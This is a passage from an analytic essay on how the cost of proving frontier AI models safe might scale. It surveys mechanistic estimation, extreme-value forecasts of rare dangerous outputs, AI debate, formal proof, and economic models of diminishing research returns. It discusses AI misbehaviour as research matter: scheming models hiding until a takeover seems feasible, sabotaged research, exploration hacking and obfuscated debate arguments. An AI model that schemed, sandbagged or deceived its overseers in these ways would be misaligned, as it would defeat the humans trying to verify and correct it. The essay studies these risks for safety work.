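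Even complete success on random networks would leave most of the plan undone. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, which he expects to be much harder. The present method starts from bell curves and tracks small departures from them, but training can make particular large departures important, and the estimator needs information about which ones matter.

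Nobody yet knows how to write that advice. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Cryptography raises a second problem, because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a model's weights could be scrambled like this, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. A developer would then have to build the method into the training run rather than apply it to a finished model.

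The remaining ingredients have had less attention. Winer would allow ordinary sampling to learn what users ask, because users' questions, unlike the model, have not been through training that rewards looking good. ARC has spent little time on real-world inputs or on the mathematical score for good behaviour. Winer says he cannot even begin to explain how one would detect good results that come about for the wrong reasons.

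### Extrapolating from the worst results

A developer who can't wait for fundamental theory might be able to learn more from ordinary tests. A test usually shows only whether the model failed. But a model's output is partly random, and a question it refuses to answer in one test might get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close each harmless-looking result came to a failure.

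Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the distribution they came from. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for a transformed version of the elicitation probability *p*:

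ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is then close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. The worst query among *n* should score at about the level that only a share 1/*n* of queries exceed. Setting *a*ψ + *b* equal to ln(1/*n*) and solving gives

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

To use the formula, a developer measures the elicitation probability of, say, 1,000 queries, takes the ten highest scores, fits the line to them, and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment. The developer then converts the forecast score back to a probability using *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

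In this model, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the chance that the worst query draws out a dangerous answer. Suppose the factor is 0.6 and *p* is one in a million for 1,000 queries. Then *p* is about one in 4,000 for 10,000 queries, one in 145 for 100,000, and one in 20 for a million. An AI model could therefore pass a test of 1,000 queries with an apparently huge margin and still fail soon after release.

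Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries seeking instructions. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% did. The method underestimated the actual value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

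The average error, however, was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The method did better at predicting how often queries would pass a fixed danger level, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. Its worst-case forecasts were closer still in a separate test of whether models would choose power-seeking or self-protective answers to multiple-choice questions.

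This method could greatly reduce the number of test queries. If the line continued to hold, a developer could extend it to estimate the risk of a deployment a thousand times larger without running another test. But Jones and colleagues tested an extrapolation of at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to the billions that popular models handle each day requires at least six. A small error in the slope also causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended, and the slope is based on only ten points.

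The developer saves less if each measurement is expensive. To keep costs down, most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact dangerous sentence, which takes a single run of the model. A safety case would need the probability of any dangerous answer, which usually means sampling many answers to the same query. A smaller trial did this with 100 and sometimes 500 answers per query. The forecasts stayed accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the worst query would produce a dangerous answer more than half the time.

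The method does not account for adaptive adversaries or scheming models, both of which matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. It assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries adapt to the model they are attacking. It also assumes that the worst query in a billion is a more extreme version of the worst in a thousand. A scheming model might behave perfectly until it saw convincing evidence that a takeover would succeed. Its elicitation probabilities in testing could be practically zero, and the ten highest scores would not reveal that such evidence would change its behaviour.

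The method is therefore better suited to misuse, where many people try variations of the same attack, than to misalignment. A developer could also use it as a warning during deployment, by tracking the worst elicitation probability as it rises and using the same line to estimate how much longer deployment can continue with low risk.

### Letting AI systems check each other

People may be unable to tell whether an AI system's work is any good, and better testing doesn't help with that. Suppose a model more capable than its reviewers writes a 100-page research report on how to make its successor safe. Checking the report properly could take the reviewers months, or be beyond them. Developers would then struggle to reward honest work in training, and would have little evidence to support a trustworthiness argument.

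In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. The judge doesn't need to read the whole argument, because one debater breaks it into parts, the other picks the part it considers weakest, and they repeat this until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle. An argument with a million steps, divided into ten parts each round, takes six rounds to reach a single step. In principle, the judge's work grows with the logarithm of the argument's length.

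In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, honest debate could settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Experiments with real models have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters answered questions about stories that the judges could not read. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. But the situation that worries safety researchers is closer to one where judges can see the same material as the debaters and are less able. Experiments have not shown a similar gain there so far, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

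Their sketch, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to prove about a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. Staff reset the data centre after each session.

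The developer has to defend four claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play; at that level of play, the model gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases; further training during deployment keeps that fraction small as the questions change; and in this setting, errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The last claim restricts the method to what alignment researchers call low-stakes settings, in which no small group of decisions can do much damage before the developer notices and retrains. Let ρ be the most damage one bad decision can do, *k* the number of decisions made before retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this bound only tenfold, so the bound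 on the average loss per decision would keep falling. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be so large that the bound would be useless. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues discuss how to extend the argument to high-stakes settings, but their main argument does not show that the chance of a single terrible act is as low as one in a million.

A dishonest debater can also make an obfuscated argument, which might have a hundred plausible steps, including a false one that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. In older forms of debate, an opponent who can't point to the false step can't win, even if it has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong.

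Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability, so it doesn't have to find the false one. If the estimator gives each of a hundred necessary steps a 99% chance of being true, and errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. The prover can challenge any probability, and the debate then continues on that claim. This gives the estimator a reason to be accurate instead of doubting everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

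The main condition is stability: the final answer must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A long chain of deductions can easily violate this. In a chain of 100 steps, raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability of the whole from 37% to 90%. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence is much less sensitive. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note that when stability fails, the protocol returns no answer, so it does not mislead anyone. But if it failed on many important questions, the method would be safe but not very useful. The result is also a theorem about ideal play, and it does not establish whether training would get real models to play that way.

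A model might deliberately avoid learning to play well by not trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The safety case needs evidence that it has not happened, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say they don't know how to get it. One suggestion is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Another is to predict from the model's internal structure whether training has reached the best play, using methods related to ARC's. Debate may therefore depend partly on progress in mechanistic estimation, so the two ideas' chances of success are not independent.

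The judges also have to reward correct answers reliably. The sketch makes this easier by excluding questions that involve value judgements. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind today. They expect steady research to strengthen it, and they argue that it would be useful even if AI systems do most alignment research, because people will still need to judge what those systems produce.

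### Proving that a system is safe

A mathematical proof covers every case at once, including those that no tester would think of. If someone proves that a program can never write to a protected part of memory, nobody needs to measure how often it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bringing this kind of assurance to AI. The approach would use a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead show only that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

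Nobody knows how to prove much of interest about the inside of a large neural network. A developer could instead let the network act only through outputs that come with proofs. For example, an untrusted AI could design the control software for a power grid and supply a proof that the software never overloads a line. A small, simple program would then check the proof, which is far easier than finding one. The check doesn't depend on trusting the AI. This is an advantage over debate, where a persuasive debater might mislead a human judge.

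The usual objection to formal proofs of AI safety is that nobody can define harm precisely enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the model behind them is accurate. Engineers have good equations for the load on a power line, but nothing comparable for how a new molecule will affect every human body or how a persuasive message will affect an election. A proof that an AI assistant "does not cause serious harm" would need equations for most of biology and society, and if those equations contained an error, the assistant could cause serious harm even though the proof was valid.

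For a narrow use, such as running a power grid or designing a chip, a proof needs only a narrow model, and the model needn't be accurate if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a proof based on a model that overestimates every load on the grid remains valid. This helps much less with a general-purpose assistant, because the more situations a system can act in, the more of the world someone has to model. General-purpose systems are also the ones for which AI companies most need safety cases.

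Even where the specification is clear, proof has taken a lot of work. The best-known measurement comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, or around 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years.

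About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and 11 into proofs specific to seL4. In the terms used earlier for safety cases, *K* was about nine and *c* about 11. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years. Earlier testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work then found 144 more. But the proof assumed, and did not show, that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

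The cost of a proof depends on the size and complexity of the statement being proved, not on a required failure rate. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined about 15,000 lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, from seL4 and two other projects. Proof length grew with the square of the statement's size, counting the definitions it relied on, so a statement ten times as large needed a proof about a hundred times as long.

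AI systems have started to lower the cost of writing these proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove the programs correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs are short, though, and someone had already written the specifications.

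*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a fairly small model, with about seven billion parameters, proved roughly 52% of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project itself, compared with 27% in earlier attempts. This doesn't show that AI could have saved half of the 11 person-years, because the theorems that a model fails to prove are probably the harder ones. The test also supplied the intermediate results to aim for, and choosing those was arguably the hardest part of the original work. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Neither study measured the person-years needed to verify a new system from start to finish, so they don't show how far the cost has fallen.

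If AI cut the work of proof a hundredfold, the 11 person-years for seL4 would become about six person-weeks. Writing the top-level specification, which took the original team about four person-months, would then be the larger task. That is still a small effort for a kernel, because engineers broadly agree on what a kernel should do. For an AI system that acts in the world, writing the specification could take far more work than the proof, and AI-written proofs would do little to reduce it.

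### Growth or a constant factor

To compare the four, suppose a developer must show that a model's rate of catastrophic failure is below *p*, and that the required *p* keeps falling. If the evidence is a run of trials without a failure, the cost grows as 1/*p*.

| Idea | How cost would grow if it worked | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimation | More slowly than 1/*p*, perhaps much more slowly | Savings of about a thousandfold on shallow, untrained networks |
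| Extreme value extrapolation | Hardly at all, as long as the fitted line holds | Forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude, with some very large errors |
| Debate | Slowly with the length of the AI's argument; no direct effect on 1/*p* | Gains when debaters know more than the judge; theorems about ideal play |
| Formal proof | Not with *p*, but with the size of the system and the specification | A complete proof for a kernel of about 8,700 lines |

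Of the four ideas, only formal proof has already changed how cost grows on a real product. Nobody has to run ten times as many tests of seL4 to claim that an error ruled out by the proof is ten times rarer. But formal proof applies to a narrower range of claims. AI-written proofs lower the cost by a constant factor, possibly a very large one, which would make proof practical for much more software. They don't make it any easier to prove a claim such as "this assistant will not help to cause a pandemic".

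For now it is best to treat extreme value extrapolation as a constant-factor saving. Within the tested range it replaces up to a thousand queries with one, though the developer loses part of that saving to a safety margin. If the forecast may be wrong by a factor of 50, a developer who needs to show a risk below one in 1,000 should look for a forecast below one in 50,000. The method would change how cost grows if its trend held indefinitely, but a reviewer has no reason to accept a forecast far beyond the tested range. It is the only one of the four that developers could apply to today's large models without a further research advance.

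Debate could slow a different kind of growth, the rise in human review costs as AI systems produce longer and more difficult work. If those costs stayed affordable, a trustworthiness argument might become possible where none exists now. The safety case would still need another way to rule out a single disastrous act, such as the sandboxing in the UK sketch.

Mechanistic estimation is the closest to error-correcting codes, the earlier example of a breakthrough, because it is meant to change how the cost of estimating the trained model's own behaviour grows, and it isn't limited to narrow tasks or low stakes. It is also the furthest from use. The rare-event results are some evidence of the right kind of growth, but they come from untrained networks with four hidden layers, and the advantage over good sampling seems to disappear in deeper networks, judging by the first round of the contest.

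## Why returns to research slow down

None of these four ideas can yet support a high-assurance case for a frontier model, so the value of a large safety programme depends heavily on what further research would find. Two simple models explain why research tends to yield less as total effort grows. One treats a field as a stock of separate problems, which researchers solve roughly from easiest to hardest. The other treats research as a search for the best idea and links the slowdown to the chance of a breakthrough.

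### A field as a stock of problems

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that progress in a field with many different problems tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, at least over a reasonable range. Cotton-Barratt uses "law" loosely, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem needs solving only once and that the problems are not too similar. He also assumes that the resources needed to solve them range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on the whole no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single problem is worth vastly more than the rest.

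Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about 1 unit of effort to solve, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, and that every solution is worth the same. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 units in total, the next ten take 100, the next ten 1,000 and the last ten 10,000. Every tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds about ten solutions.

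To put this in symbols, let the number of problems that cost between *c* and *c* + d*c* be *k* d*c*/*c*. This puts the same number of problems, about 2.3*k*, into every factor of ten. Let *b* be the average benefit of a solution and *c*₀ the cost of the cheapest. Solving everything up to a cost of *C* takes total effort *R* = *k*(*C* − *c*₀) and gives total benefit *B* = *bk* ln(*C*/*c*₀). Eliminating *C* gives

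*B* = *bk* ln(1 + *R*/(*kc*₀)).

Once *R* is much larger than *kc*₀, each doubling of resources adds about 0.69*bk*, and one more unit of effort adds about *bk*/*R*. The value of that extra unit therefore halves each time *R* doubles.

Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt considered two extremes, in which researchers either know how much effort every problem takes and what solving it is worth, and choose perfectly, or know nothing and work on all the problems at once. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases. For the second case, he used a spreadsheet to model 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, an extra unit of effort would be worth half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000. In the spreadsheet its value fell only by a factor of 1.4, because the effort was spread over fewer and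 fewer unsolved problems. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubts that this matters much in practice, since more questions emerge in most fields as they grow.

The assumptions about benefits matter more. If harder problems tend to be more valuable to solve, returns fall more slowly. For example, if the benefit of a solution grows as the square root of the resources needed to find it, the same calculation makes total progress grow as the square root of total resources. A tenfold increase in resources then roughly triples total progress, whereas under the logarithmic law it would add only a fixed amount.

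The law also doesn't cover breakthroughs. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery is much larger than the next biggest, because progress there would come in a jump that no smooth curve could describe. He suggests treating such a discovery as a single problem of unknown difficulty. A sceptic therefore can't use the law to argue that AI safety has no such discovery left to make, because the law was derived by assuming there is none.

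Cotton-Barratt also says that returns may be higher than the law implies early in a field's life, and lower late in it. The formula above shows how the early exception can arise. While *R* is small compared with *kc*₀, progress is nearly proportional to effort, because researchers are still working through problems that all take about as little effort as the easiest one. A logarithmic curve fitted to those first years would underestimate how much progress the next doubling of *R* would bring. Later, a field may run out of problems that anyone can solve.

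### Exponential spending and linear progress

A logarithmic law is easiest to test in a field whose resources grow exponentially. If total resources grow at a steady rate *g*, so that *R* = *R*₀e^(*gt*), then ln *R* rises by the same amount every year, and under the law progress is linear in time. Resources in many fields grow roughly this way, because the economy grows exponentially and a field may keep a constant share of it for decades.

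Cotton-Barratt applies this to medical research. Suppose resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months per decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then adds about 0.6 months of healthy life, and a doubling adds about 14 months. A donor who increases the total by 3% today puts the field about a year ahead. But the gift becomes a smaller share of the total as other spending grows, and after about 23 years the lead shrinks to half a year. Other researchers would have solved many of the same problems anyway, so much of the benefit comes from solving them sooner.

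The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already reached the same law in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that first-rate discoveries accumulated linearly while the resources of science grew exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. He suggested the limits of scientific instruments as a possible explanation. Cotton-Barratt says he found Rescher's work only after deriving the law from his own model, which makes their agreement a little more convincing. But the number of first-rate discoveries is an unreliable measure of progress. If historians judge each decade by its own standards and pick about the same number of great discoveries from each, the count will rise linearly however fast science advances.

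Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's law on publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured investment by the number of people working in a discipline and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic law held for the mature disciplines, but a square-root law seemed to fit their early phases better. The relation fluctuated strongly, which he attributed to cycles in scientific progress. Mathematics and physics behaved alike even though nineteenth-century mathematicians hardly depended on instruments, which counts against Rescher's explanation.

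If a programme multiplies a field's total resources by eight, a square-root law raises the field's total progress to 2.8 times its previous level. Under a logarithmic law, a field that has already been through ten doublings of resources reaches only about 1.3 times its previous level. Wagner-Döbler's result would therefore favour a large programme in a new field. But he counted leading contributors, and Cotton-Barratt warns that it is unclear how well their number tracks progress. A young discipline could attract eminent mathematicians quickly without solving its main problems any faster. The result also covers only two disciplines in one century.

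Wagner-Döbler found that other kinds of mathematical output, namely new formulas, theorems and axioms, showed constant or even increasing returns. The higher the standard of quality, the more slowly output grew, so a field's total output can keep growing while its best work becomes harder to produce.

Drug development is a more recent example. When Cotton-Barratt wrote, the number of newly approved drugs in the United States had risen about linearly, while the resources going into them had grown exponentially. The law implies this pattern, but the pattern isn't strong evidence for the mechanism, because stricter regulation could also make each new drug more expensive even if chemists had plenty of easy targets left. Cotton-Barratt accepts that running out of easy targets may not be the whole explanation.

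Logarithmic returns can be better than they sound when each step of progress cuts costs by a percentage. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. Cotton-Barratt explains it by assuming that improvements multiply, so that two ideas that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If each doubling of effort yields the same number of ideas, it also yields the same percentage saving. The cost of a safety case might fall in the same way. If each doubling of safety research cut it by 20%, an eightfold increase would roughly halve it. That would be valuable to an industry with many cases to write, but it would not make impossible cases feasible.

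### Research as a search for the best idea

The other model suits a field in which a single good method replaces all the worse ones. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) treats each research attempt as a random draw from a distribution of possible production techniques. Producers use the best technique found so far, so a new one matters only if it is better. He wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

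Records become rarer as the search goes on. Among *n* independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/*n*. The expected number of records after *n* draws is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58.

On average, there are 5.2 records in 100 draws and only 9.8 in 10,000. The numbers are the same for any continuous distribution of ideas. The economist Charles Jones (2023) proves a closely related theorem in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. After many draws, the chance that the next one beats the current record is about 1/*n*, apart from some random variation, whatever the distribution looks like.

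How much a new record improves on the old one depends on the upper tail of the distribution. Suppose first that the tail is thin and exponential, so that the share of ideas worth more than *x* is e^(−*x*) and the average idea is worth 1. An idea that beats the record then beats it by 1 on average, however high the record is. The best of *n* ideas is therefore worth about ln *n* + 0.58 on average, which is also the average number of records. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the value of the best idea from 5.2 to 9.8, so a hundred times as much research doesn't even double it. This is the logarithmic law again, derived without any assumption about the costs of different problems.

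Now suppose the tail is heavy and follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so that the share of ideas better than *x* is 1/*x*². An idea that beats the record is on average twice as good as the record it beats, however high that record is. The best of *n* ideas grows as the square root of *n*, so going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises it tenfold on average, from about 18 to about 177.

Jones works out several of the many distributions that lie between or beyond these two. With a bell curve, the value of the best idea grows even more slowly than with the exponential, as the square root of ln *n*. With a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve, the value of the best idea grows faster than any power of ln *n* but more slowly than any power of *n*. For the simplest lognormal, going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies that value by a bit less than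 four.

In this model, the speed at which returns fall and the chance of a very large idea both depend on the shape of the same tail. After a field has made 10,000 draws, about one new record in 100 would be ten times as good as the old one if the tail is Pareto, but fewer than one in 10³⁸ would be if the tail is exponential. It is therefore inconsistent to assume that returns are logarithmic because the tail is thin and then add a generous chance of a breakthrough. Anyone who expects a huge idea now and then should also expect returns to fall more slowly.

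However, a field's past progress may not show whether the value of its ideas has a thin or a heavy tail. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is worth 100 and the values of the rest follow the exponential distribution. A field that has tried 100 ideas has a 1% chance of having found one worth 100, so its progress will almost certainly look logarithmic. After 10,000 ideas the chance is 63%. Slow progress so far is some evidence against a heavy tail, but it does little to rule out valuable ideas too rare to have appeared yet.

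Records are also rare, so anyone who sees only the ideas that set them has little data. A field with 10,000 attempts behind it has had about ten records, no more than the number of points used to fit each line in the extreme value forecasts of model behaviour. Fitting the tail of past ideas and extending it to ideas ten times better carries much the same risk as extending those forecasts. A researcher could do better by also noting the value of ideas that came close to setting a record, but few fields keep that data.

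### Combining old ideas

Money doesn't buy draws directly. Some draws may be much cheaper than others, and in a crowded field several teams may pay for the same one. Jones starts from the fact that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. If a researcher can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. With a thin exponential tail, the best recipe is worth about ln(2^*N*), or 0.69*N*. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so progress is proportional to the number of ingredients.

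This could make returns in a thin-tailed field much better than the logarithm alone suggests. For example, a tool for reading a model's internal state might be useful on its own and also help check whether debate training has worked. But someone has to find out which combinations are useful. When Paul Romer, another economist, presented such calculations, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that people can discard bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do when they ignore nearly all lines of play. That is plausible in cooking and chess, but in AI safety it may take an expensive experiment to learn that a combination doesn't work.

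Jones also uses patents to test which tail is more realistic. In Kortum's model, new ideas come from a Pareto tail and each improves on the record by a certain percentage on average, so a constant number of patents per year sustains steady growth. This fitted the facts well when Kortum wrote, as American inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model, the tail is thin and each new idea improves only slightly on the last, so steady growth needs more and more ideas. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to American inventors.

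Changes in patent law could explain some of that increase. Jones therefore also looks at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it stayed fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. He concludes that the evidence favours thin tails and many combinations, but admits that no measure of innovation is solid. If he is right, the economy has grown through a rising number of small ideas rather than a few enormous ones. This counts somewhat against betting on a single great idea, but an average over the whole economy could hide individual fields with much heavier tails.

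### The measured fall in research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues published the most influential measurements of the slowdown. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a useful quantity, such as chip density or crop yield, divided by the number of researchers trying to raise it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth for ever.

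Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen almost everywhere. Chip density has kept growing by about 35% a year, but keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A 2017 version of the study reports that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In a large sample of firms, the average fall was about 10% a year, and more than 85% of them saw a decline.

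Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Growth slowed by a factor of less than two, so the rise in effort accounts for most of the fall in productivity. In the published version, Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate.

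The size of the fall in these figures depends on what counts as a unit of progress, so they support the sceptic less clearly than they first seem to. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about every ten years and chip density about every two, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Returns were logarithmic if progress is measured in doublings of density, but increasing if it is measured in the number of transistors on a chip, which rose roughly as the fifth power of effort.

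Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make this their main objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. They also object that Bloom and colleagues switched units between case studies. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement for chips and crops, but as a number of extra years of life for medicine, because life expectancy has tended to rise linearly.

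Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For chips, it almost certainly is. Guzey and colleagues show that four adjustments could together eliminate the 18-fold rise. These include leaving out research on other products and assuming that the most talented engineers moved to software. But only the first of the four, which reduces 18 to 8, comes from the original study. The others rest on guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

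Their criticism of the economy-wide figure is stronger. That figure relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Total factor productivity fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Recessions, regulation and bad management all affect it, so a 41-fold fall in research productivity on this measure doesn't mean that good ideas became 41 times harder to find.

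The newest estimates separate the supply of ideas from their effect on growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input rose on average, with no systematic long-term decline. Firms whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain fell.

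Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the data were too noisy to confirm the increase, and firms were producing three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar. Yet the stock market valued the average new patent less than it used to. The article's explanation is that productive firms no longer take business from unproductive ones as readily as before.

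Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. In Jones's thin-tailed model, the number of patents per researcher can stay constant while each patent adds a smaller percentage to productivity. Fort and colleagues would then find a steady supply of ideas, even though Bloom and colleagues would find that each researcher contributes less to growth. The lower market value of patents fits this account, but the steady link between patents and productivity fits it less well. Patents are also only a rough measure of progress. Firms may have learned to split one invention into several patents, and a measure of breakthroughs that compares the wording of patents doesn't capture how much an invention was worth.

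Research methods also improve. The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them, by working more efficiently as well as by putting in more effort. It notes that growth has usually accelerated over the long run of history. Better tools let a field make more draws, so they can partly or wholly offset the slowdown for as long as they keep improving.

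For safety research, the dispute means that the choice of output measure matters. Researchers could keep producing new test methods and monitoring techniques at a steady cost, much as firms have kept producing patents, while the cost of a safety case hardly changed. That would happen if each new method improved only slightly on the last, or if developers were slow to adopt the good ones. More research funding might help produce better methods, but it would do little to speed up adoption.

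## What has been measured about returns in safety research

Estimating the returns to safety research requires measuring the resources that went in and the progress that came out. It also requires separating safety progress from the general improvement of AI models, because a more capable model may score higher on a safety test without any safety research. Nobody has done all of this for the whole field. The closest thing to a measured returns curve comes from one narrow problem, making image classifiers hard to fool. The rest of the evidence consists of cost comparisons, one experiment with automated researchers, and guesses by people who know the field.

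### Counting the inputs

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people were working on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so the technical workforce doubled in about three years. He counts organisations and teams that focus on AI safety, which leaves out many researchers who study related problems under another name.

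The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counts papers instead, using software to sort them by topic. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), it found about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Annual output rose by 315% over that period, doubling about every two and a half years.

These two counts can't cover the same field. The articles average 5,000 a year, which would be about 17 for each of McAleese's 300 technical researchers. Most must come from people he didn't count, such as academics who work on the reliability of image recognition.

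Spending on safety research is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest charitable funder, gave roughly $50 million in 2023. But AI companies employ many of the researchers and own most of the computing power, and they don't publish comparable figures.

How large a programme looks depends on who is counted as a safety researcher. Suppose there are 600 specialists, and 10,000 researchers in neighbouring fields who each contribute a tenth as much to AI safety as a specialist does. The neighbouring researchers are then equivalent to another 1,000 specialists, so a programme that hires 600 more specialists raises the total by 38% instead of doubling it. If they each contribute only a fiftieth as much, the same programme raises the total by 75%. People in the field disagree widely about how much these researchers contribute relative to specialists, and nobody has measured it.

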